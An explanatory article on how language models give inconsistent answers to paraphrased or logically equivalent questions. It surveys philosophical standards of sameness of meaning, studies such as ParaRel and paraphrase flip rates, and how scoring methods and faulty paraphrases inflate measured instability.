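# Inconsistency of language models across paraphrased and logically equivalent inputs

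## When do two sentences say the same thing?

Language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and their answers can depend on how a question is worded. Two questions that mean the same thing should get the same answer, or at least answers that don't contradict each other, a property researchers call consistency. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it gives Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower under every wording.

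In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested Google's 2018 model BERT-large on the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a seventeenth-century Dutch statesman. They used cloze queries, sentences with a gap to fill, and restricted the model's answers to a list of places. For "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" the model chose Amsterdam, which is correct. It chose Madagascar for "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" and Luxembourg for "Adriaan Pauw is a ___-born person".

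Madagascar and Luxembourg are wrong answers on any reading, but the three sentences do not mean exactly the same thing. "Native to" fits a country better than a city, and a family can leave a place soon after a child is born there. Before an experimenter counts a changed answer as a fault, someone has to decide when two wordings mean the same thing. Philosophers of language have several competing answers to that question.

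### What a language model is, and how to question it

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers build one. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

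P(token *i* | token 1, token 2, …, token *i* − 1)

Training on text, often trillions of words of it, adjusts the model's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a pretrained model, or base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. (BERT is also a pretrained model, but it learned by filling gaps in sentences rather than by predicting the next token.) Developers then usually train the model further on examples of requests with suitable responses, and then on responses that people have ranked. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind that answers questions in a chatbot. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, and consists of the user's question, any instructions from the developer, and any earlier conversation.

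A model's answer depends on its weights and the prompt. Answering a question doesn't change the weights, so earlier conversations don't affect a new one unless text from them is added to the prompt, as it is in chat products with a memory feature. An experimenter who wants independent answers has to leave that text out. This makes models easier to test than people, who will soon notice if they hear one question in twenty wordings and will try to keep their answers consistent. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, models answered a political questionnaire and a reworded version of it in separate sessions, so that no answer to one could affect the other.

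Within a conversation, a model's earlier answers become part of the prompt and may affect its later answers considerably. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers asked a question such as "Is chess physically demanding?", inserted "Yes" or "No" as though the model had given that answer, and then asked a second question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differed in one token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from that token.

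The same prompt can also produce different answers by chance, because a chatbot often picks its next token at random, weighted by the probabilities. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) removed this randomness with a fixed rule for picking tokens, so that a changed answer would reflect the wording. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) did the same by setting the models' "temperature", which controls the amount of randomness, to zero, though one of their models, OpenAI's o4-mini, did not offer the setting.

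### Four standards of sameness

The coarsest way to compare two sentences is by truth value. Philosophers call what an expression picks out as things are its extension, and the extension of a whole sentence is its truth value. This standard sorts all statements into two groups, true and false, so "Madrid is the capital of Spain" counts as the same as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Whales are mammals", because all three are true.

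A finer standard also considers how things could have been. The intension of an expression is what it picks out in each possible situation. For a sentence, this is the set of situations in which it is true. Spain could have made Seville its capital while France kept Paris, so the Madrid and Paris sentences differ in intension. "It is not the case that Madrid is not the capital of Spain" has the same intension as the plain sentence, because there is no possible situation in which one is true and the other false. These two sentences are also logically equivalent, which is a stronger relation because logic alone guarantees that they agree, whatever "Madrid" and "capital" mean. On the usual philosophical view, "The glass contains water" and "The glass contains H2O" also agree in every possible situation, but this was discovered through chemistry and doesn't follow from logic alone.

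Some theories of meaning look inside the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) surveys several of them, including theories of structured propositions, on which the meaning of a sentence is something built from the meanings of its parts. "Robin loves Batman" means, roughly, the ordered triple of Robin, loving and Batman. "Batman loves Robin" has the same parts in another order and means something else. On this view the double negation about Madrid differs in meaning from the plain sentence, because negation occurs in it twice and in the plain sentence not at all. "Madrid is the capital city of Spain" keeps the structure and, near enough, the concepts. (Anyone who thinks that "capital city" adds the concept of a city will want a better synonym.)

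The finest standard is the wording itself, and only an exact repeat meets it.

| Compared with "Madrid is the capital of Spain" | Same truth value? | Same intension? | Same structure and concepts? | Same words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "It is not the case that Madrid is not the capital of Spain" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Madrid is the capital city of Spain" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
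| "Madrid is the capital of Spain" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table is this neat only for sentences that mean the same thing whoever says them. If Elvis and Aretha Franklin both say "I am singing", they use the same words, but what one says can be true while what the other says is false.

Truth value, intension and structure each fail to match exactly what people ordinarily mean by "the same thing". Truth value is too coarse. Intension does much better, but it can't distinguish between statements that could not have been false. "If Kennedy was shot, then Kennedy was shot" is true in every possible situation. So is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. The two therefore have the same intension, even though a child can see that the first is true and mathematicians took centuries to prove the second.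 They differ in structure, but so do "It's windy and rainy today" and "It's rainy and windy today", whose parts are in a different order, and hardly anyone would think those two differ in meaning.

The philosopher Max Cresswell put forward an argument from double negation that sentences with the same intension nevertheless have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as follows. Suppose that two statements, C and D, are true in exactly the same situations but differ in meaning. The negation of C is simply the proposition that is true exactly when C is false. C and D are false in the same situations, so they have the same negation, and therefore the same double negation. The double negation of C is true exactly when C is, and likewise for D. If truth conditions are enough to fix a proposition, C and D are each their own double negation, so they are identical after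 all.

Someone who defends finer distinctions in meaning can avoid this conclusion by denying that each statement has only one proposition that is true whenever the statement is false, but must then explain what "not" means in some other way. The dispute is still open.

Most experimenters use a standard close to intension. The instructions for writing paraphrases in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) require the "same truth conditions, no new sub-questions". In *PSF-Med*, a study of models that answer questions about chest X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) kept a paraphrase only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. This is the intension test with X-rays in place of possible situations. Faghih and colleagues used a stricter test. They had a language model check whether two questions carried the same assumptions and could replace each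 other in the same context, and a second program check that each question entailed the other. Elazar and colleagues were less strict and accepted "quasi-paraphrases", which need only be close enough for practical purposes, so they put "born in" and "native to" in the same group.

### Equivalent statements that people treat differently

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a pair of statements about someone who is thinking of applying for a job:

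- You have 40% chances of succeeding.
- You have 60% chances of failing.

If an applicant must either succeed or fail, a sentence giving the success rate and one giving the matching failure rate are true in exactly the same situations. Psychologists studying framing effects found that people who read the success rate are nonetheless more inclined to expect a good outcome, and so more likely to apply.

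Two sentences have the same intension if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. Philosophers call anything that is sensitive to a difference between such sentences hyperintensional. Formally, a phrase H that attaches to a sentence is hyperintensional if "H A" can be true while "H B" is false for two sentences A and B with the same intension. The standard candidate is "the applicant believes that", because a person can apparently accept one of two equivalent statements and not the other. "It is not the case that" is not hyperintensional, because only the truth value of the sentence after it matters. "Necessarily" is not hyperintensional either, because it depends on nothing finer than that sentence's intension.

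Behaviour can also be hyperintensional, as the job applicant's is. So responding differently to two equivalent statements does not alone set a language model apart from people. Whether it is a mistake depends on the task. A model asked for the chance of success should answer 40% after either statement, but if asked which statement would better encourage a nervous applicant, it should not say that they are equally good. For most factual questions, the correct answer depends only on the situation, so if a model answers equivalent wordings differently, at least one of its answers is wrong or incomplete.

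### A test in two halves

A standard of sameness sorts inputs into groups using an equivalence relation, which must meet three conditions: every input is equivalent to itself; if *x* is equivalent to *y*, then *y* is equivalent to *x*; and if *x* is equivalent to *y* and *y* to *z*, then *x* is equivalent to *z*. A model meets the standard if it always gives matching answers to equivalent inputs. Faghih and colleagues write this requirement as *f*(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*x*)), where *f* is the model, *x* is a question and *T* is any rewording that keeps its meaning.

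Measuring consistency requires deciding which answers match. Faghih and colleagues treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Elazar and colleagues counted two different cities as contradictory answers for a birthplace, but not a city and the country it lies in. Under this rule, "France" is compatible with both "Paris" and "Lyon", although those two contradict each other. A model could answer "Paris", then "France", then "Lyon", and only a direct comparison of the two cities would show the contradiction. Some questions also have several right answers. For example, Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria. Elazar and colleagues left such cases out of their consistency scores.

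Coarse standards are harder to meet than fine ones because they cover more pairs. A model that gives matching answers whenever two inputs share an intension must also do so whenever they share structure and concepts. The test can therefore provide information about a model's grain, or how finely its answers divide one meaning from another. If the answers stay the same when a synonym replaces a word but change under double negation, their grain is finer than intension. On questions that ask only whether something is true, a model that was always correct would answer "yes" to the Madrid sentence, its double negation and the Paris sentence, and so would reveal no grain finer than truth value. Finer distinctions appear in a model's errors, or in richer outputs such as probabilities and recommendations.

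A test of consistency must check more than whether answers to equivalent inputs match, because a model that answers "yes" to everything meets every standard in the table. Elazar and colleagues included a similar baseline in their experiment, which always gave the most common answer for each type of fact, whatever person or product the query was about. It scored 100% for consistency and 23.1% for accuracy, while BERT-large scored 61.1% for consistency and 48.1% for accuracy.

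The second half of the test therefore uses pairs of sentences whose difference in meaning changes the right answer. A difference in meaning is not enough by itself, since the Madrid and Paris sentences both deserve a "yes". Negation is an easy way to produce suitable pairs. Elazar and colleagues note that a consistent model should complete "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" differently. Questionnaire designers have used the same idea, called a balanced key, for decades, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) recounts. They ask for the same content in a positive and a negative form to see whether respondents answer according to the content or simply favour one answer word.

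Gu and Chen put rewordings that should keep the answer and rewordings that should reverse it into the same family of questions. One family starts from the premises that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining. The base question is "Is the ground wet?" Three rewordings should also get "Yes". One replaces the conditional premise with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", one asks "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?", and one asks whether the ground "is made wet". The fifth version, "Is the ground not wet?", should get "No". A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct, so a model that always answered "Yes" would fail despite getting four right.

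This scoring is strict and combines consistency with accuracy, so a model that gave five wrong but mutually consistent answers would also fail. It has a gap when the correct answer to the base question is "Cannot be determined", which Gu and Chen allow as an answer, because that answer stays correct after the negation. No two questions in these families have different correct answers, so a model that always chose "Cannot be determined" would pass all of them, and its failure would show only in the other families.

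Real models can come close to such fixed answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan asked two of Google's medical models whether particular findings were present in a chest X-ray, and counted how often the yes-or-no answer flipped when only the wording changed. MedGemma-27B flipped on 9.4% of the questions and the smaller MedGemma-4B on 18.2%, which makes the larger model look about twice as dependable. The researchers then replaced each X-ray with a blank grey image. The larger model gave the same answer in 85.0% of cases and the smaller one in 66.4%. When they substituted another patient's X-ray, the larger model changed its answer 19.6% of the time and the smaller one 30.8%. Part of the larger model's steadiness therefore probably came from making little use of the image. Swapping patients' X-rays is a rough version of the second half of the test, because both patients may be free of the finding,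 in which case the answer should stay the same.

Two questions with the same meaning often share fewer words than two that need opposite answers. Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original question, so the paraphrases they kept are worded noticeably differently. "Is the ground wet?" and "Is the ground not wet?" need opposite answers but differ by one word. A system that judged sameness by shared words would tend to fail on both kinds of pair, changing its answer for the paraphrase and keeping it for the negation.

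## How often does a paraphrase change the answer?

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues measured how often a paraphrase changes a model's answer for short factual statements. They assembled ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or the maker of a product. Each kind of fact has between 2 and 20 patterns. The patterns for birthplace, for example, include "X was born in Y" and "X is native to Y". The researchers turned each pattern into a cloze query by replacing X with a name and Y with a blank.

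### Comparing answers in pairs

A fact with *n* patterns gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of patterns. The consistency score is the share of those pairs that produce the same answer:

consistency = (pairs with the same answer) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The three sentences about Adriaan Pauw's birthplace make three pairs. BERT-large completed each sentence with a different place, so no pair matched and the score for those sentences is zero. If a model gives the same answer to eight of nine patterns and a different answer to the ninth, only 28 of the 36 pairs match, so that one answer lowers the score from 100% to 78%.

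BERT-large's overall consistency of 61.1% is an average over the 31 kinds of fact that allow only one right answer. Its accuracy of 48.1% comes from using one standard pattern for each kind, and it fell to 29.5% when every pattern had to produce the right answer. The perfectly consistent baseline scores 23.1% on both measures, so BERT-large beat it by only 6.4 points on the stricter one.

BERT-large's consistency varied widely by type of fact, with 92% for capital cities and 44% for ownership. It was also higher for facts the model got right with at least one phrasing (65.2%) than for facts it never got right (48.1%).

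Elazar and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. At the position of the gap, a model computes a long list of numbers from which it derives the answer. These lists mostly grouped by sentence pattern rather than by fact. The lists for Wales and another country in the same pattern were more similar than the lists for Wales in two patterns, such as "The capital of Wales is ___" and "Wales's capital, ___". This grouping does not seem to cause the inconsistency, and most of what the lists encode apparently has little effect on the answer. The capital-city queries showed the same grouping, yet their answers nearly always agreed. Across the kinds of fact, the strength of the grouping had almost no correlation with consistency, except in one version of BERT.

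The researchers then tried to train the inconsistency away. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, and they added a term to it that grows when two patterns for the same fact lead to different probabilities. If *Qₙ* and *Qₘ* are the model's probabilities for the candidate answers under patterns *n* and *m*, the added term is

*L*c = Σ [ *D*(*Qₙ* ‖ *Qₘ*) + *D*(*Qₘ* ‖ *Qₙ*) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of patterns and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Three kinds of fact served for training and 25 others for testing. On those 25, the consistency of the smaller model BERT-base rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and its accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Further training without the new term had already brought consistency to 60.9%, so the term itself accounts for about half of the gain. When the researchers used the new term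 alone and dropped the ordinary gap-filling exercise, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy collapsed to 16.9%, which is below the baseline. The model had become more consistent largely by ceasing to give right answers.

### Larger models and other languages

BERT is small by later standards. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) removed duplicate and ambiguous entries from ParaRel and used it to test LLaMA, Meta's family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights. They also tested Atlas, a much smaller model that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering.

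| Model | Consistency | Accuracy, standard pattern | Right on every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 60% | 48% | 29% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 71% | 75% | 43% |
| Atlas-base, 330 million weights | 74% | 80% | 42% |

Scale improved accuracy far more than consistency. The largest LLaMA has more than a hundred times as many weights as BERT-large, and it scored 27 points higher on accuracy and 11 points higher on consistency. Within the LLaMA family, each doubling in size added about one point of consistency. Retrieval had a larger effect than scale: when Hagström and colleagues switched it off in Atlas-base, which is slightly smaller than BERT-large, consistency fell from 74% to 60%, though Atlas's developers had not trained the model to work without retrieval.

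Models were less consistent in other languages than in English. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) used machine translation to extend ParaRel to 45 more languages, and tested multilingual versions of BERT and of a related model, RoBERTa. Both models averaged 43% consistency across the languages. In English, multilingual BERT scored 53%, the same as the English-only BERT. Its consistency in Japanese was almost as high, at 52%, but its accuracy there was only 15%. Part of the agreement came from the model answering different wordings with the same common word, whether or not it was right, much as the baseline does. Removing the full stop from the end of the Chinese sentences raised consistency from 46% to 51%.

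When a model answers in full sentences instead of filling a gap with a word or short phrase, measuring consistency requires judging whether differently worded answers agree. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) used a program trained to recognise paraphrases to judge answers to TruthfulQA, a question set that targets popular misconceptions. Among Meta's OPT models, agreement rose unevenly from 27.7% for the smallest to 37.6% for one about twenty times larger, while accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.2%. Consistency and accuracy can therefore move in opposite directions as models grow, at least on TruthfulQA. OpenAI's far larger GPT-3 reached 62.2% agreement on a sample of 100 questions.

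### How changed answers cancel out

Developers usually report a model's performance as its average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers ten questions, first in their original wording and then in a paraphrase:

| Questions | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Right | Right |
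| 5, 6 | Right | Wrong |
| 7, 8 | Wrong | Right |
| 9, 10 | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Total right** | **6 of 10** | **6 of 10** |

Accuracy is 60% with both wordings, but four of the ten answers flipped. Two went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, so the changes cancel out in the accuracy figure. Anyone who sees only the two averages will conclude that the wording made no difference.

The ranking of models can stay stable even when paraphrasing changes individual answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each paraphrased five ways. Scores fell significantly, but the order of the models stayed much the same. A stable ranking is useful for choosing between models but is little help in judging whether the answer to a particular question is reliable.

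### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

In July 2026, Faghih and colleagues published a study that directly counted how often paraphrasing changed a model's answer. They used two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and MATH-500 (harder problems). They tested 13 models: four from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1; two from Meta's Llama 3 series; and seven from Alibaba's Qwen series, including six sizes of Qwen-3.

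GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each request included a hint about either structure (reorder the clauses, use safe synonyms, switch between active and passive) or tone (such as formal, casual, polite or inquisitive). The candidates then had to pass the filters on shared words, meaning and mutual entailment, and human annotators agreed with the outcome for 92–98% of the pairs they checked. On GSM8K this left about eight paraphrases per question. For the factual questions, four of the 13 tested models, including GPT-4.1-mini, graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed.

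The measures are easier to follow with one model's results beside them. These are for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA.

| Measure | Definition | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Share of questions right in the benchmark's own wording | 76.3% |
| Average accuracy | Share of wordings right for each question, averaged over questions | 73.7% |
| Majority accuracy | Share of questions for which "correct" is the commonest grade across wordings | 75.1% |
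| Mismatch rate | Share of questions whose original grade differs from the commonest grade | 9.1% |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | Of the questions right in the original wording, the share whose commonest grade is not "correct" | 5.8% |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | Of the questions not right in the original wording, the share whose commonest grade is "correct" | 13.5% |
| Right on at least one wording | Share of questions with one or more correct answers | 85.7% |
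| Right on every wording | Share of questions with only correct answers | 58.5% |

Out of 405 questions, GPT-4.1 went from right to wrong on 18 and from wrong to right on 13. The 13.5% flip rate does not mean that gains outnumbered losses, because the two flip rates have different denominators.

Faghih and colleagues also report the share of paraphrase sets with more than one grade, and three measures of how evenly the grades divide. The first is the average share of wordings that get the most common grade. The second is the chance that two wordings picked at random get different grades, which is 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is the share of wordings with each grade. If a model is right on eight wordings out of ten, this is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 32%. The third is entropy, which is zero when all the grades are the same and rises as they divide more evenly.

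Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. However, the mismatch rate reached 23.3%, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades. The smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, had the highest mismatch rate, on MATH-500. Of 129 problems, 18 went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, so its majority accuracy fell by only 4.7 points even though 30 results changed.

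For Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, gains and losses cancelled exactly. Its accuracy was 16.9% both in the original wording and by majority, yet its mismatch rate was 23.1%. The published rates imply that 22 of the 385 questions went from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right, which together make up 11.4% of the questions. The other half of the mismatches were moves between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which are inconsistent but don't change whether the model answered correctly. The mismatch rate therefore overstates how often correctness changed on the two factual benchmarks.

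Stronger models had lower mismatch rates. GPT-4.1's rate was 3.1% on GSM8K, 4.9% on MATH-500 and 13.9% on SimpleQA. Among the Qwen-3 models, the rate on GSM8K fell from 17.7% for the smallest to 4.1% for the largest. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, these two rates fell to 12.5% and 3.1%. But on SimpleQA, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six sizes. The Qwen-3 models got at most 5% of those questions right, so most of their changes were again between a wrong answer and no answer.

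Gains and losses did not always balance. On GSM8K, all 13 models had lower average accuracy on the paraphrases than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. On TruthfulQA, eight models did worse on the paraphrases and five did better. If paraphrasing only changed answers at random, accuracy on GSM8K should not have fallen for all 13 models. Either the models do better with the benchmark's own wording, which may have been in their training data, or some of the paraphrases are harder or faulty.

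### Wording or chance

Some answers would have changed even if the wording had not. To measure how many, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in a follow-up that October titled *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models seven wordings of each question and took five randomly sampled answers to each wording. With Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, and two answers to different wordings did so 17.2% of the time. Answers differed more across wordings than across repeats of the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

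Even when models picked tokens by a fixed rule, repeating the same question changed the correctness of 0.2% to 4.9% of answers, because of small variations in how computers carry out the calculation. Rewording the question changed up to 16.4%. Wording therefore accounts for most of the flips in these comparisons, but chance could account for much of a mismatch rate of 2% or 3%, like that of the strongest models on GSM8K.

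### Right once and right every time

In the ten-question example, the model answers eight questions (80%) correctly in at least one wording and four (40%) correctly in both. Its accuracy of 60% lies between the two. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the corresponding figures are 85.7% and 58.5%, and accuracy on the original wording is 76.3%. Faghih and colleagues call the difference between the upper and lower figures the reliability gap. They interpret the upper figure as a measure of the model's knowledge and the lower one as a measure of what a user can depend on.

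The argument for the upper figure is that lucky guesses are rare when a question is open-ended. A model that did not know the capital of France would have thousands of cities to choose from. This argument works for capitals, but less well for questions with two or three plausible answers, because a model that switches between them will probably give the right one at least once in nine attempts. The upper figure is therefore better treated as an upper bound on what the model knows.

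Both figures also depend on how many wordings the researchers try. Let *A* be the share of all reasonable wordings of a question that the model answers correctly. For *k* wordings picked at random,

chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − *A*)*ᵏ*

chance that all are right = *Aᵏ*

When *A* is 0.9, the chance that all the answers are right is 81% for two wordings, 59% for five and 12% for twenty. Adding wordings can only raise the upper figure and lower the lower one.

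In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on about twenty variations of each problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K in the original wording, 99.2% when a problem needed only one right answer to count, and 38.2% when every answer had to be right. Many of the variations go beyond what other researchers call paraphrase. Some recast the problem as a computer program or present it from a farmer's or a detective's point of view. When a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions, 48.9% of the answers that had been right became wrong, compared with 11.7% when blank space was added. The 38.2% is a fair measure of how often Phi-4 gets a problem right in all of about twenty quite varied presentations, but it does not mean that a user who rewords a problem once has a 62% chance of a wrong answer.

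Thakur and colleagues also found that when the wording changes, strong models' answers go from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right, whereas weak models often show the opposite pattern. This is partly because a model that answers 95% of the original questions correctly can improve on only the remaining 5%.

The formulas also show how two models with the same average can suit different jobs. Suppose one model is right on every wording of half the questions and never right on the rest, while another is right on half the wordings of every question. Both average 50%. Over five wordings, the first gets at least one right answer on 50% of questions, and all five right on those same questions. The second gets at least one right on 97% of questions and all five right on 3%. The second model is much better if a program or a person can check each answer and try again, while the first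 is much better if nobody checks.

Real models also differ in this way, but less sharply. Faghih and colleagues' October study compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini with the small Qwen-3 1.7B on a benchmark of instructions that a model must turn into correct calls to other software. The two models had nearly equal average accuracy, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when a model had to succeed on all five wordings of an instruction and 6.8 points behind when one success was enough. In about half of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, these two criteria ranked the models in opposite orders.

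### Letting the model reword the question

If a model often succeeds on some wording of a question, giving it several wordings might help. In their July study, Faghih and colleagues told models to write paraphrases of a question and then give one final answer using all the versions. When they tried this self-paraphrasing on part of SimpleQA, the share of correct answers rose for six of seven models.

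| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

Self-paraphrasing hardly helped GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3 8B. GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose by 3 points and its share of incorrect answers by 29, because it attempted many questions it had previously declined. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 was the only model in the table that gained correct answers without a large rise in incorrect ones. The experiment measured accuracy on only one wording of each question, so it doesn't show whether self-paraphrasing makes answers more consistent.

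### The newest models tested

The newest model with published flip rates is GPT-5.4-Mini, released in the first half of 2026, and most of the detailed results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well flip less on school arithmetic, where the rates were already low for GPT-4.1. It is unknown whether they also flip less on questions at the edge of their knowledge.

In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions, with five paraphrases of each, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. DeepSeek Reasoner and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to wording. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that training methods and reasoning matter more than size, but the five models differ in too many ways to separate these causes.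 *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing changed their answers on 8–23% of the items, but gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out, leaving no detectable overall change.

Two other recent studies compare averages. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared decisions under 262 original prompts and their paraphrases, and found that rewording had little effect on how often the models chose each option overall. Opposite changes in individual decisions could cancel out in those rates, as they do in accuracy. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (November 2026) puts questions about H5N1 bird flu in five wordings and asks each wording 30 times. It converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, averages the 30 lists for each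 wording, and compares the five averages. Averaging removes much of the effect of chance, but two wordings can have similar averages even when many of their individual answers disagree.

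## How much of the instability comes from the tests?

A test can record a changed answer even when the model didn't react to the wording. The scoring method may have scored one of the answers incorrectly, the paraphrase may have changed the meaning of the question, or the model may have changed its answer by chance. Researchers have found that each of these accounts for some of the published instability.

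### Misread answers

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording came from the scoring. They tested seven models, four small open ones and three from OpenAI and Google, on six benchmarks, with the questions put into 12 templates. A template is the text around a question, such as the instruction, the answer labels and the requested reply format. One template labels the options [A] to [D] and asks for a reply of the form "Option [choice]", while another numbers them 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:".

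On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues scored the open models in two ways. The older method, log-likelihood scoring, takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer. In the newer method, the model writes a reply, and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether the reply matches the correct answer.

The choice of method made an enormous difference for Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Under log-likelihood scoring its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28, or 28 points. With a judge, the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a point, around an average of 90%. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't spread over more than about 0.025, so the figure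 is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

Guessing would get 25% on questions with four options, so with some templates the log-likelihood method probably failed to detect Gemma-2's answer. If a template asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option", the model will predict "I" as the next word, and the probabilities it gives to the letters at that point may be only weakly related to the option it would choose. Older models showed the same effect, and for Llama 2 a judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8. Fixed rules can also work well. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as the judge's.

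Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may come more from how models are evaluated than from a flaw in the models, but their own manual check was less reassuring. Three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked in all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same correctness in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
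| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| **All six** | | **73%** |

Correctness therefore changed at least once for 80 of the 300 questions, and for almost half of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The measure is strict, because one different result out of 12 counts against a question. But it also treats two different wrong answers as agreement, which matters most for SimpleQA, where GPT-4.1-mini got only 16% of the questions right in the original wording when Faghih and colleagues tested it.

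Gemma-2's steady average on ARC-Challenge is compatible with all this. Take 1,000 questions and suppose that 860 of them never change, while the other 140 are right or wrong with equal probability, independently in each template. The number of right answers then has a standard deviation of

√(140 × ½ × ½) ≈ 5.9

which is 0.6 points of accuracy, about what Hua and colleagues measured. Half a point of variation is what one should expect even if one question in seven is a coin toss.

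*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also reports stable average scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. Wording accounted for only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score, while the choice of questions accounted for about 80%.

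Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the format but not the questions. Their experiment gives a strong reason to distrust log-likelihood scores across templates, but it doesn't test the effect of rewording a question. It also doesn't explain the flips that Faghih and colleagues counted, because the models in that study gave free-form answers and several judges had to agree on the grades for factual questions.

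### Paraphrases that change the question

If a paraphrase changes the question, a good model should change its answer. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that they withdrew an earlier version of their test, partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers and made every model look less consistent than it was.

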